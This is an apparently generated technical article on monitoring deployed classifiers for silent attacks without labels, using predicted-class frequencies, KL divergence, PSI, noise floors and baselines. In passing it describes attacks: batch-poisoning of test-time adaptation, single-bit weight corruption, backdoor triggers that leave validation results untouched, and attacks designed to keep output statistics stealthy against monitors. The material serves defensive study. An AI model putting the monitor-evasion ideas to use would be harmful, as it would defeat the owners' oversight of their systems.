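# Detecting silent attacks on deployed classifiers without labels

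## What a silent attack is and what can be seen without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to separate fraudulent card payments from genuine ones, online platforms use them to find posts that break the rules, and cars use them to read road signs. A silent attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes a deployed classifier wrong on some inputs without causing an outage, an error message or any other obvious fault. Predictions keep arriving at the usual speed and in the usual format.

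Owners of deployed classifiers often cannot check for an attack by tracking accuracy, because that requires comparing predictions with the correct answers, called labels, which may come late or never. They can still monitor label-free signals, which are statistics computed from the model's inputs, outputs or internal states without the correct answers. The simplest are the predicted-class frequencies, the share of predictions that fall in each class over a window of traffic.

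### Why the correct answers are missing

A bank usually learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period". *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the loan has to play out before its outcome is known.

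Early labels are a skewed sample. Fraud comes to light quickly, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out, while most genuine payments are labelled genuine only after a fixed period. Accuracy measured on the first few weeks of labels is therefore mostly accuracy on fraud.

Sometimes the model's decision prevents the label from existing, a problem that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls endogenous censoring. A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. An attack that made a credit model reject good applicants would therefore leave no repayment records showing that they would have repaid.

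Content moderation shows how large the gap is. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.7 billion such statements over 180 days, and platforms made 42% of the decisions fully automatically. According to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Even if all those appeals had fallen within the same 180 days, they would have covered less than 5% of the decisions. The 30% is also not an error rate for all decisions, because people appeal the ones they think are wrong, and the author of a harmful post that stayed up has no reason to appeal.

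An owner can pay people to label a sample of inputs. But NIST (2026), the US standards institute, cites researchers who describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A small sample also helps only against attacks that affect many inputs. If an attack affects one input in 10,000, a random audit of 500 predictions has about a 5% chance of including an affected input.

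### Four routes of attack

An attacker can alter a model's inputs without changing the model, for example by changing how a road sign looks to a camera. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale measurement on commercial systems, found that some known attacks worked every time against certain functions, but that attacks overall succeeded much less often than academic work had suggested.

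Poisoned test-time adaptation is an attack on models that keep updating on the unlabelled inputs they receive. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that one user's malicious inputs can change the predictions other users get for unmodified inputs.

A third way to attack a classifier is to corrupt its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while they are in memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated this on a graphics card in *GPUHammer* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that flipping a single bit in their tests could cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Nvidia advised owners to switch on error correction, but a later Toronto attack defeated that protection on four workstation cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Because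 hardware protection is incomplete, owners have a reason to monitor the model's behaviour as well.

Finally, an attacker can implant a trigger, a pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer when it appears in an input. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker contaminates public training data, and a model trained on it behaves normally until the trigger appears. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021), instead altered models that had already been trained. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a change can with high probability produce any desired output on the trigger without affecting results on the owner's secret validation set.

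That result matters because an owner without live labels still has old ones and could rerun a labelled test set every night. This would reveal severe damage from corrupted weights, but it would miss the alterations that Tyukin and colleagues describe. It would also miss altered inputs, because the model itself is sound. If the model updates itself, the test would run on a different version from the one that served the day's traffic.

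### How one user's inputs can change another's predictions

Classifiers do worse when the inputs in service differ from those in training, for example because of fog or a worn camera sensor. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives so that it adjusts to such conditions. One widely used method, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), processes inputs in groups called batches and changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values in a steady range.

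For each internal feature x, a normalisation layer computes

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the feature's mean, σ its standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. In an ordinary deployed model all four numbers are fixed. Tent discards the stored μ and σ and recomputes them from the current batch. Then it adjusts γ and β so as to lower the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p ln p over the classes, which amounts to making the model more confident. By default this adjustment follows the predictions for the current batch and takes effect on the next one.

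On CIFAR-10-C, a test set of deliberately degraded images in ten classes, Wang and colleagues cut the error at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing μ and σ alone cut it to 17.3%, nearly nine-tenths of the gain. But in a shared service, this step also makes one user's predictions depend on other users' inputs.

Suppose a batch contains four pictures from four users, and one feature has the values 1, 2, 3 and 2. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the third picture's value of 3 becomes +1.41 before scaling, well above average. If the fourth user instead sends a picture with the value 10, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to 3.54, and the third picture's value becomes −0.28, slightly below average. The third picture has not changed, but the later layers receive a different number, so its predicted class may change. If μ and σ had been fixed from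 training, the other users' pictures would have made no difference.

In a larger batch, a single odd input moves the mean less, so an attacker needs several that push the same way. On ImageNet-C, a similar collection with 1,000 classes, over 92% of Wu and colleagues' targeted attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled 5% of the batch. They made the generous assumption that the attacker knew the model's parameters and could read the other inputs in the batch. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, study a weaker attacker, who has a copy of the original model but sees neither the other users' inputs nor the adaptation method. The weakness requires batches, so methods that adapt to each input separately avoid it, though Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

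Adjusting γ and β gives an attacker a second, slower way to cause errors. Malicious inputs in one batch can distort these parameters and so harm predictions in later batches, even if the attacker has stopped sending inputs by then.

### Untargeted, class-wide and input-specific attacks

For detection, how much an attack breaks matters more than how it was carried out. An untargeted attack degrades the model as a whole. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) corrupted the weights of ten models and brought them down to chance accuracy, which is the accuracy of always naming the most common class. Models damaged this badly can still produce quite different outputs. *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, by Özdenizci and Legenstein, describes networks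 that have turned into random output generators, whereas *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) reports corrupted models in which one class becomes the most likely output for any input.

A class-wide attack makes the classifier mislabel a whole class, for example by labeling every dog as a cat. *DeepNcode* (2024) lists variants that misclassify several classes as one target class, or one class as another, with or without trying to preserve how the remaining classes are classified. An input-specific attack affects only inputs the attacker has chosen, either a single picture or any input that carries a trigger.

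Real attacks don't always fit these definitions exactly, because they can lower accuracy on inputs they were meant to leave alone. Özdenizci and Legenstein tested two attacks designed to leave other inputs unaffected, using an undefended ten-class network with a clean accuracy of 92.3%. The class-wide attack misdirected 99.1% of the source class and lowered accuracy on the other classes to 84.4%. The attack on one image at a time always succeeded and lowered accuracy on the other images to 88.1%.

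This toy example leaves out that collateral damage. It has a window of 1,000 pictures from ten equally common classes and a classifier that makes no mistakes until someone attacks it.

| Situation | "Cat" | "Dog" | Each of the other eight | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Untargeted, output stuck on "cat" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Untargeted, random output | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 | about 900 |
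| Class-wide, dogs become cats | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Input-specific, 5 pictures from each class become cats | 145 | 95 | 95 | 45 |
| Input-specific, one dog becomes a cat | 101 | 99 | 100 | 1 |

The owner can see every column except the last, and can spot a stuck output without statistics. Random output is just as harmful, but it doesn't change the counts here, only because the ten classes were equally common to begin with. A fraud model that guessed at random between two answers would flag half of all payments, and the bank would notice within minutes.

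The class-wide attack stands out here because dogs make up a tenth of the traffic. If they were one picture in a thousand, the same attack would change only one prediction. When nothing is wrong, a class with a true share of one-tenth usually gets between about 80 and 120 predictions in a window of this size, so an input-specific attack that brought the cat count to 145 would look odd, but one that brought it to 101 would not.

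Nguyen and Nguyen observe that when an attack on an adapting model pushes some inputs in a batch towards a target class, similar benign inputs shift too, so a class-wide attack makes the model predict the target class conspicuously often. Their own attack aims to cause errors only on inputs with the trigger and to keep label-free output statistics close to those of an unattacked model, a property they call distributional stealth.

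### What a monitor can read

Four kinds of quantity are available without labels:

- The inputs can be summarised by features such as brightness or payment size. Altered inputs and poisoned batches may leave traces there, but corrupted weights cannot.
- Predicted classes are the one thing almost every owner has, including a company that rents its classifier from someone else.
- Scores, the probability or confidence that a classifier attaches to a prediction, can shift while the predicted class stays the same. Some services do not return them.
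- Internal states are the values that pass between the layers of a network, among them the μ and σ of an adapting model. Reading them takes access to the model itself, and NIST lists poor visibility into model components as a general gap in monitoring.

Solozobov adds sources of evidence outside the model, such as disagreement with a second model and signs from the surrounding business process. His test on about 590,000 card transactions also shows a limit of unlabelled data. His combined monitor caught every simulated drift that changed the input features, but it missed changes in which payments were fraudulent when the features kept their old distribution. In that experiment, the transactions changed while the model stayed fixed. Corrupted weights change the model but not its inputs, and the outputs can shift as a result.

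Predicted classes differ from the other quantities because all four routes end in them. An attack that makes a classifier wrong where it used to be right must change at least one predicted class. These changes may visibly shift the class frequencies or be lost among thousands of ordinary predictions, depending on the attack and on the clean baseline, the frequencies an owner would expect with no attack under way. Participants in NIST's workshops said that setting baselines and "deviation thresholds" is an unsolved part of monitoring in general. For silent attacks, the problem is to determine which of the readable quantities change, by how much, and compared with what. The usual measure for class frequencies is KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ.

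## Comparing predicted-class frequencies with a baseline

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of class shares are identical and grows as they move apart. To compute it, the owner counts how many of the last n predictions fell in each of the C classes and divides each count by n. This gives the current shares q, which the owner compares with the shares p of the clean baseline:

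D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

The sum runs over the classes and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Classes predicted more often than in the baseline add to the sum and classes predicted less often subtract from it, but the total is never negative.

The attack in the earlier toy example redirects 5% of a 1,000-picture window to "cat", taking 5 pictures from each of ten classes. Five of those 50 pictures were already cats, so "cat" rises from 10% to 14.5%, and each of the other nine classes falls from 10% to 9.5%. "Cat" contributes 0.145 × ln(0.145/0.1) = 0.0539 to the divergence. Each of the others contributes 0.095 × ln(0.095/0.1) = −0.0049, or −0.0439 for all nine. The total divergence is 0.0100. Whether this value is large depends on how much divergence chance alone produces in 1,000 predictions.

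### Direction and empty classes

The divergence between the current class shares, q, and the baseline shares, p, depends on which comes first. If a fraud model usually flags 1% of payments and now flags 5%, D(q‖p) is 0.041 and D(p‖q) is 0.025. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends D(q‖p) because it measures how surprising the current traffic would be if the baseline still held. D(q‖p) reacts more strongly when a rare class grows, which suits attacks that push inputs towards a target class. It reacts less when a class shrinks; for example, a fall from 5% to 1% gives only 0.025.

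The direction also determines how an empty class affects the divergence. A class with no predictions in the current window contributes zero, by the convention that 0 × ln 0 = 0. The attack that turned every dog into a cat therefore has a finite divergence, 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139, whereas D(p‖q) would be infinite. But if the baseline has an empty class, a single prediction in that class makes D(q‖p) infinite.

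The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every class so that no share is exactly zero. The result depends on how much is added. Suppose one of ten classes never appeared in a baseline of 10,000 predictions and then appears once in a window of 1,000, while the other classes keep their proportions. If the empty class is given a baseline share of 10⁻⁸, that one prediction produces a divergence of 0.0105, enough for an alarm at the usual 5% level. Adding half a prediction to every baseline class instead gives a divergence of about 0.002. The second result is more sensible, since 10,000 predictions are too few to show that a class is as rare as 10⁻⁸.

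Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 10⁻⁸ to every bin of a histogram and reports drift when the divergence exceeds 0.10. The training data is the first argument of the divergence, so bins that are empty after deployment inflate the result. With bins one unit wide, a single empty bin that held 1% of the training data is enough to raise the divergence to about 0.13. In a sample of 200, chance alone leaves such a bin empty 13% of the time.

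*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* proposes a gentler correction that spreads one extra observation evenly over all the classes. The correction was designed for a measure related to KL divergence that gives no usable value when either set has an empty class. In the paper's simulations with automatically chosen bins, the uncorrected measure gave a usable value in only 4 of 1,800 comparisons. Predicted classes are less likely to be empty than the bins of a finely binned measurement, but a classifier with 1,000 classes will still leave many of them empty in a short window.

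### Other measures of the same change

Monitoring tools report several other measures, most of them closely related to KL divergence. Here are their values for four attacks from the toy example, with a baseline of exactly 10% per class and no smoothing.

| Attack | KL, D(q‖p) | Total variation | Chi-squared | Jensen–Shannon | Population stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog becomes a cat | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.0000025 | 0.00002 |
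| 5 pictures from each class become cats | 0.0100 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.0024 | 0.0190 |
| All dogs become cats | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.043 | infinite |
| Output stuck on "cat" | 2.303 | 0.900 | 9.000 | 0.526 | infinite |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |q − p|. It is the easiest measure to explain because it is the share of predictions that would have to change class to turn one set of frequencies into the other. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends its complement, the overlap between the two sets, for explaining results to non-technical staff. But chance alone produces an average total variation of about 0.038 in a window of 1,000 predictions with ten equally frequent classes, so a value of 0.045 does not mean that someone has tampered with 4.5% of the predictions.

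Chi-squared divergence is Σ (q − p)²/p. For small changes, KL divergence is about half of it, which gives a quick check on reported figures. In one of Ba's worked examples, a chatbot sorts bank customers' messages into five categories. Ba reports a KL divergence of 0.0284 for one week. But the chi-squared divergence of the same shares is 0.190, so the KL divergence should be near 0.095, and recomputing it gives 0.097.

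Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences of each set of shares from the average of the two sets. It stays finite when classes are empty and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. For small changes, it is about one-eighth of the chi-squared divergence, and Ba shows that the measures detect such changes equally well once each has the right threshold. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that Jensen–Shannon divergence is less sensitive to change because it is bounded, but its noise is smaller as well as its raw value.

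The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, D(q‖p) + D(p‖q), which simplifies to Σ (q − p) ln(q/p). For small changes, it is about twice the KL divergence. Because it includes both directions, it is infinite when either set has an empty class.

### The noise floor

Suppose nothing has changed and every prediction is an independent draw from the baseline shares. The current shares will still differ a little from the baseline. Write Δ = q − p for the difference in one class. When Δ is small,

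q ln(q/p) ≈ Δ + Δ²/(2p)

Over all classes the Δs add up to zero, because both sets of shares add up to one. Only the squared terms remain, so

2n · D(q‖p) ≈ Σ nΔ²/p

The right-hand side is the statistic of Pearson's chi-squared test. An estimate of a class's share p from n draws has variance p(1 − p)/n, so each class contributes 1 − p to the sum on average, and the C classes contribute C − 1 in total. The average divergence when nothing has changed is therefore (C − 1)/(2n), which is the noise floor.

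By Wilks' theorem, 2n · D(q‖p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of C − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. There are C − 1 degrees of freedom rather than C because the counts must add up to n. For ten classes, 2n · D(q‖p) exceeds 16.92 by chance in about 5% of windows, so the 5% threshold for the divergence is 16.92/(2n).

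| Predictions in the window | Average divergence from chance | 5% threshold, KL | 5% threshold, PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0225 | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.00045 | 0.00085 | 0.0017 |

The divergence of 0.0100 from the 5% redirection would therefore be below the threshold in a window of 200, just above it in a window of 1,000, and almost twelve times the threshold in a window of 10,000. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so a monitor that tested every hour would raise about one false alarm a day.

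The approximation doesn't depend on how common each class is, provided no class is too rare. Ba gives the traditional rule that every class should have an expected count of at least five. The fit is very good for ten equally common classes. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, simulated a million windows of 1,000 and found a 5% point of 17.05 for n times the PSI, against 16.92 in theory. With very few classes, the approximation needs more observations to become accurate. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) compared the exact distribution of Pearson's statistic with the chi-squared curve for equally common classes. The largest gap between them first fell below 2 percentage points at 77 observations for four classes and at 1,591 for two. An owner with two classes can use exact binomial probabilities instead.

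When some classes are rare, simulation is safer. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues draw many artificial windows of the right size from the baseline shares, compute the statistic for each, and use the value that 5% of them exceed as the threshold. If the monitor uses smoothing, the simulation should use it too. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) gives a bound that holds for any window size and baseline, but it is cautious. For ten classes, it leads to a 5% threshold of about 18.5/n, more than twice the approximate 8.5/n.

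The assumption most likely to fail in deployment is that predictions are independent. If a camera sends ten nearly identical frames of every scene, 1,000 predictions carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the true noise floor is ten times what the formula gives.

### When the baseline is an estimate

So far the baseline shares have been exact. In practice the owner estimates them from a finite number of clean predictions, m, and the baseline then has sampling noise of its own. If the baseline and the window come from separate inputs, the noise floor becomes

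(C − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

and the threshold grows in the same proportion. A baseline ten times as long as the window raises both by 10%, and one of equal length doubles them.

Ba calculates that with five classes and samples of equal size, omitting the second term raises the false-alarm rate from a nominal 5% of windows to about 32%, and simulations give a similar rate. For ten classes, the same formula gives 49%.

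A longer window can only partly make up for a short baseline. As n grows, the noise falls towards (C − 1)/(2m) but never below it. For detection, the two samples together are equivalent to nm/(n + m) predictions compared with an exact baseline, and this number is always less than m. An owner who needs the equivalent of 780 predictions needs a window of about 850 with a baseline of 10,000, or about 3,500 with a baseline of 1,000. With a baseline of 700, no window is long enough.

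### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 cut-offs come from

Banks use the PSI to check whether today's borrowers still resemble the ones a credit model was built for. By custom, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace both the index's name and its cut-offs to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis used the numbers in an example and did not derive them from a statistical test.

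The cut-offs are the same for every sample size and number of classes. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from ten equal classes with no shift. The index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50, in 0.9% of samples of 100, and practically never in samples of 200. When they introduced a shift with a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. A large sample should give an index below 0.25 when the true value is 0.1, but a small sample often does not. A small bank would therefore often rebuild its model over a shift that a large bank would only investigate.

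Large samples are the bigger problem for an owner worried about attacks. du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million windows at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 predictions, and the index never reached 0.10 by chance. There were no false alarms because the threshold is far above the noise, about 60 times too high for a window of 10,000. With ten equal classes, an attacker would have to redirect about 12.5% of all traffic to one class to bring the index to 0.10, and about 21% to bring it to 0.25, however many predictions the owner collected.

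*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, still lists fixed cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2. The textbook code also uses a fixed limit, 0.10, but applies it to the KL divergence in one direction instead of the sum of both. With ten balanced classes, an attacker could redirect about a fifth of the traffic without exceeding this limit.

Thresholds based on the noise floor have the opposite weakness, because with enough traffic they flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. In a sample of 100,000, 2n · D is 10, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the change is almost certainly real even though it hardly matters.

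Potgieter and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the change exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether any change exists. This is sound, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. For 20 equal classes and 10,000 observations, it is only 0.15 percentage points per class, so the test can still flag very small changes. An owner can instead set a fixed tolerance. For example, allowing each of ten equal classes to move by half a percentage point means accepting a true divergence of up to about 0.00125 on top of the noise.

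### How many predictions reveal a 5% redirection

During an attack, the measured divergence is on average the true divergence plus the noise floor. For the 5% redirection in a window of 1,000, this average is 0.0100 + 0.0045 = 0.0145, which is above the threshold of 0.0085. But individual windows vary around the average, and some will fall below the threshold.

The probability of detection, called the power of the test, comes from the noncentral chi-squared distribution. This is the earlier distribution shifted upwards by a parameter λ, which here is about 2n times the true divergence. With ten classes and a 5% threshold, 80% power requires λ = 15.65. The window must therefore contain

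n = 15.65 / (2 × 0.01002) ≈ 780 predictions

of which the attack has changed about 35. Potgieter and colleagues calculate λ from the chi-squared divergence instead, which would give about 700. The two versions agree only for very small changes, and 780 is the more cautious figure. A window of 200 would reveal this attack only 22% of the time, and a window of 1,000 about 90% of the time.

Detecting smaller attacks requires far longer windows, because the divergence falls with the square of the redirected share. With the same power, detecting an attack that redirects 1% of the traffic takes about 18,000 predictions, and detecting one that redirects 0.1% takes about 1.7 million. At 0.01%, it takes about 174 million, and the baseline would have to be even longer.

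### Number of classes and the target's usual share

This square law follows from the chi-squared approximation. Let an attacker redirect a share ρ of all traffic to a target class whose usual share is t, drawing evenly on everything that arrives. The target's share rises by ρ(1 − t), and every other class shrinks by the fraction ρ. Putting these differences into ½ Σ (q − p)²/p gives

D ≈ ρ²(1 − t)/(2t)

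With C equally common classes, t is 1/C and the formula becomes ρ²(C − 1)/2. For ρ = 5% and ten classes it gives 0.01125, about 12% above the exact value.

The approximation works when the target's gain is small compared with its usual share. When the target is rare, the approximation greatly overstates the divergence, because the exact value grows only with the logarithm of 1/t. For 1,000 equally common classes and ρ = 5%, the approximation gives 1.25, while the exact divergence is 0.15.

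The table shows how much the choice of target matters when there are ten classes and the attacker redirects 5% of the traffic.

| Target's usual share | Share under attack | Exact divergence | Approximation | Predictions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 6,260 |
| 30% | 33.5% | 0.00286 | 0.00292 | 2,740 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.0100 | 0.0113 | 780 |
| 2% | 6.9% | 0.0377 | 0.0613 | 210 |

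When most posts are harmless, an attacker trying to pass off harmful posts as harmless can stay hidden much more easily than one trying to flood a rare category.

The number of classes has two opposing effects on detection. If all classes are equally common, having more of them makes the target class rarer and the attack easier to detect. A 5% redirection then takes about 3,140 predictions to detect with two classes, 780 with ten and roughly 350 with 100. The figure for 100 classes needs checking by simulation because the expected count per class is only 3.5. But extra classes also add noise. If the target class keeps its usual 10% share and the remaining traffic is spread over 99 classes instead of nine, the divergence is still 0.0100, but the window needed grows from 780 predictions to about 2,000.

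The divergence also depends on which classes the redirected inputs come from. If all 45 changed predictions in the toy example had originally been "dog", the "dog" share would have dropped to 5.5% and the divergence would have been 0.021 instead of 0.010. About 370 predictions would then have been enough to detect the attack, even though the number of wrong answers would have been the same.

An owner can also use these relations in reverse to convert a measured divergence into a share of redirected traffic. For example, a divergence of 0.0145 nats in a window of 1,000 predictions, minus the noise floor of 0.0045, corresponds to redirecting about 5% of balanced traffic to one class. *How much is too much?* (2025) similarly converts deviations from Benford's law, the expected pattern of leading digits in figures such as company accounts, into an equivalent share of contaminated data. A share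 is easier to understand than a number of nats, but it doesn't establish that traffic was redirected, since an ordinary change in traffic can produce the same divergence.

If the owner knows which class an attacker would favour, merging all the others into one improves detection. In the 5% example, merging leaves the divergence at 0.0100, because the other nine classes shrink in proportion, but it cuts the degrees of freedom from nine to one. About 390 predictions are then enough for 80% power. An owner who doesn't know the target can test each of the ten classes separately, using a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This takes about 660 predictions, still fewer than the 780 needed for the full comparison.

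## Choosing the baseline and allowing for ordinary change

The noise floor allows for chance, but the traffic also changes. Card fraud rises and falls, and people ask a chatbot about different things at midnight than at noon. The ideal clean baseline is what the classifier would predict right now if nobody had attacked it. An owner usually can't observe that, so they have to choose a substitute, and every substitute has some error.

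### Validation sets and frozen traffic

The easiest baseline to obtain is the labelled validation set on which the owner tested the classifier before deployment. A later attack on the live service can't have altered the results of that test. Because the set is labelled, the results also show how often the classifier mistakes each class for another.

A validation set can be a poor baseline because its class mix may not match real traffic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, note that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes, while real traffic is rarely balanced. Suppose the validation pictures come equally from ten classes, but 30% of the pictures in service are cats and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Even with a perfect classifier and no attack, the divergence is 0.154 on the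 first day. An attack that makes the classifier label every dog as a cat in balanced traffic produces a smaller divergence, 0.139.

A frozen period of past traffic, such as the first month after launch, has the real mix of inputs that the service receives. Keeping it needs little more than storage, but the owner has to assume that nobody attacked during that month, and the baseline goes out of date. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which automated classifiers labelled a sample of ChatGPT messages. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. With just those two classes, that change alone gives a divergence of 0.084 from a year-old baseline.

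According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the mix of topics also changed, with writing falling from 36% to 24% of messages and seeking information rising from 14% to 24%. If all other topics count as one class, the divergence is 0.052, about what an attacker would cause by redirecting 12% of balanced ten-class traffic to one class.

### Rolling windows and earlier cycles

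A rolling baseline, such as the previous four weeks, keeps up with gradual change and is just as easy to compute. But an attack that starts abruptly makes up a quarter of the four-week baseline after one week and all of it after four. From then on the true divergence is zero, although the classifier is still wrong. An owner who missed the alarm in the first weeks would not get another until the attack stopped.

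Rolling baselines also handle daily and weekly cycles badly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues used classifiers to sort 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant by topic. On desktop computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming ranked above games on weekdays but below them at weekends. On phones, health came first at every hour. A divergence can't be calculated from these ranks, but they suggest that a monitor with short windows should compare Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings, and keep desktop and phone traffic separate.

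Using the same hour in earlier weeks as the baseline removes daily and weekly cycles but leaves a smaller sample. Four earlier Mondays provide four times as much data as the hour under test, which raises the noise floor by 25% compared with an exact baseline. Yearly seasons are harder to remove because last December's traffic is a year out of date, and a new service has no data from last year.

Another way to remove a cycle is to make both windows as long as the cycle, so that the ups and downs average out within each. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, tried this on pressure measurements from water distribution networks to detect a leak. Their detector reacted to weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly to the leak when they were one week long.

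Hinder and colleagues also worked out which changes each kind of reference window misses even with unlimited data. Two adjacent sliding windows miss any pattern that repeats with a period equal to the window length, so a recurring attack with that period would cancel out, just as weekends do, if it was already under way when monitoring began. A fixed reference misses a repeating pattern only if the pattern's average also equals the average in the reference period. A growing reference, which keeps everything since the start, misses only changes that end before monitoring begins and leave the traffic at its earlier average. With limited data, however, a growing reference consists mostly of old traffic and goes out of date as a fixed one does.

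### Paired baselines

For a paired baseline, the owner runs an unattacked copy of the model on the same inputs as the deployed model and compares their predictions. This doesn't require past traffic. If today's traffic contains more cats, both models receive them, so the extra cats alone don't make the predictions differ.

For any one class, the difference between the two shares is

q − p = (1/n) Σ (a − b)

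where the sum runs over the n inputs, a is 1 if the live model puts the input in that class and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the copy. Inputs on which the two models agree contribute nothing. The variation therefore depends on how often the models disagree, not on which inputs happened to arrive.

Running the model and its copy on the same inputs makes the comparison far more precise. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the two models disagree at random on 1% of inputs. The average divergence is then about 0.1/n, compared with 9/n for two separate samples of n inputs each. For a window of 1,000 predictions, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.009. If the model is fixed and the copy is exact, the two should hardly ever disagree, and the owner can simply count the predictions that differ.

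Running a copy of the model on all traffic doubles the computation, but the owner can run it on a sample instead. The owner also has to keep the copy where the attacker can't access it. A paired baseline works well for detecting corrupted weights, but it can miss altered inputs, which can cause the same errors in both models, and a trigger implanted before the owner made the copy, which will be in both.

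Models that adapt continuously are a harder case because they have no fixed baseline. Last week's class frequencies came from an earlier version of the model, and the current version might give different ones on the same inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore compare an attacked model with one that adapts without the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, they report a KL divergence of 0.006 between the two models' distributions of predicted classes.

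Researchers can make this comparison because they know which inputs are malicious, but a model's owner doesn't. A copy that adapts to all the same traffic as the live model takes in the same malicious inputs, while a copy that doesn't adapt will differ from the live model even without an attack. In Wang and colleagues' test on heavily degraded images, adaptation lowered the error by 26.5 percentage points, so the adapted and unadapted models must have disagreed on at least that share of the images, with no attack. An owner could let the copy adapt only to inputs from trusted users, but the copy would then adjust to somewhat different conditions than the live model.

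### Why an attack and a change in traffic can look the same

Without a paired baseline, an owner has to decide whether a shift in predicted classes comes from the classifier or from the world. The difficulty follows from a simple identity. Write π for the true class frequencies and M for the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of inputs from true class j that the classifier assigns to class i. The predicted-class frequencies are

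q = Mπ

An attack changes M, the matrix of probabilities of each predicted class given the true class, while label shift, a real change in how common each class is, changes the class frequencies π. The owner sees only the product Mπ = q, the frequencies of the predicted classes. With ten classes, M contains 90 unknown numbers and π another nine, but q gives only nine equations, so the owner can't tell from q alone whether M or π has changed.

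Take a bank where 2% of payments are fraudulent. Its classifier catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments, so it flags

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.78%

of all payments. If an attack halves the catch rate to 45%, the classifier flags 1.88%. It would also flag 1.88% if nobody attacked it and fraud fell to about 0.99% of payments. For 100,000 payments, the numbers are as follows.

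| | Normal | Catch rate halved | Fraud falls to 0.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 2,000 | 2,000 | 989 |
| Fraud caught | 1,800 | 900 | 890 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 980 | 980 | 990 |
| **Total flagged** | **2,780** | **1,880** | **1,880** |
| Fraud missed | 200 | 1,100 | 99 |

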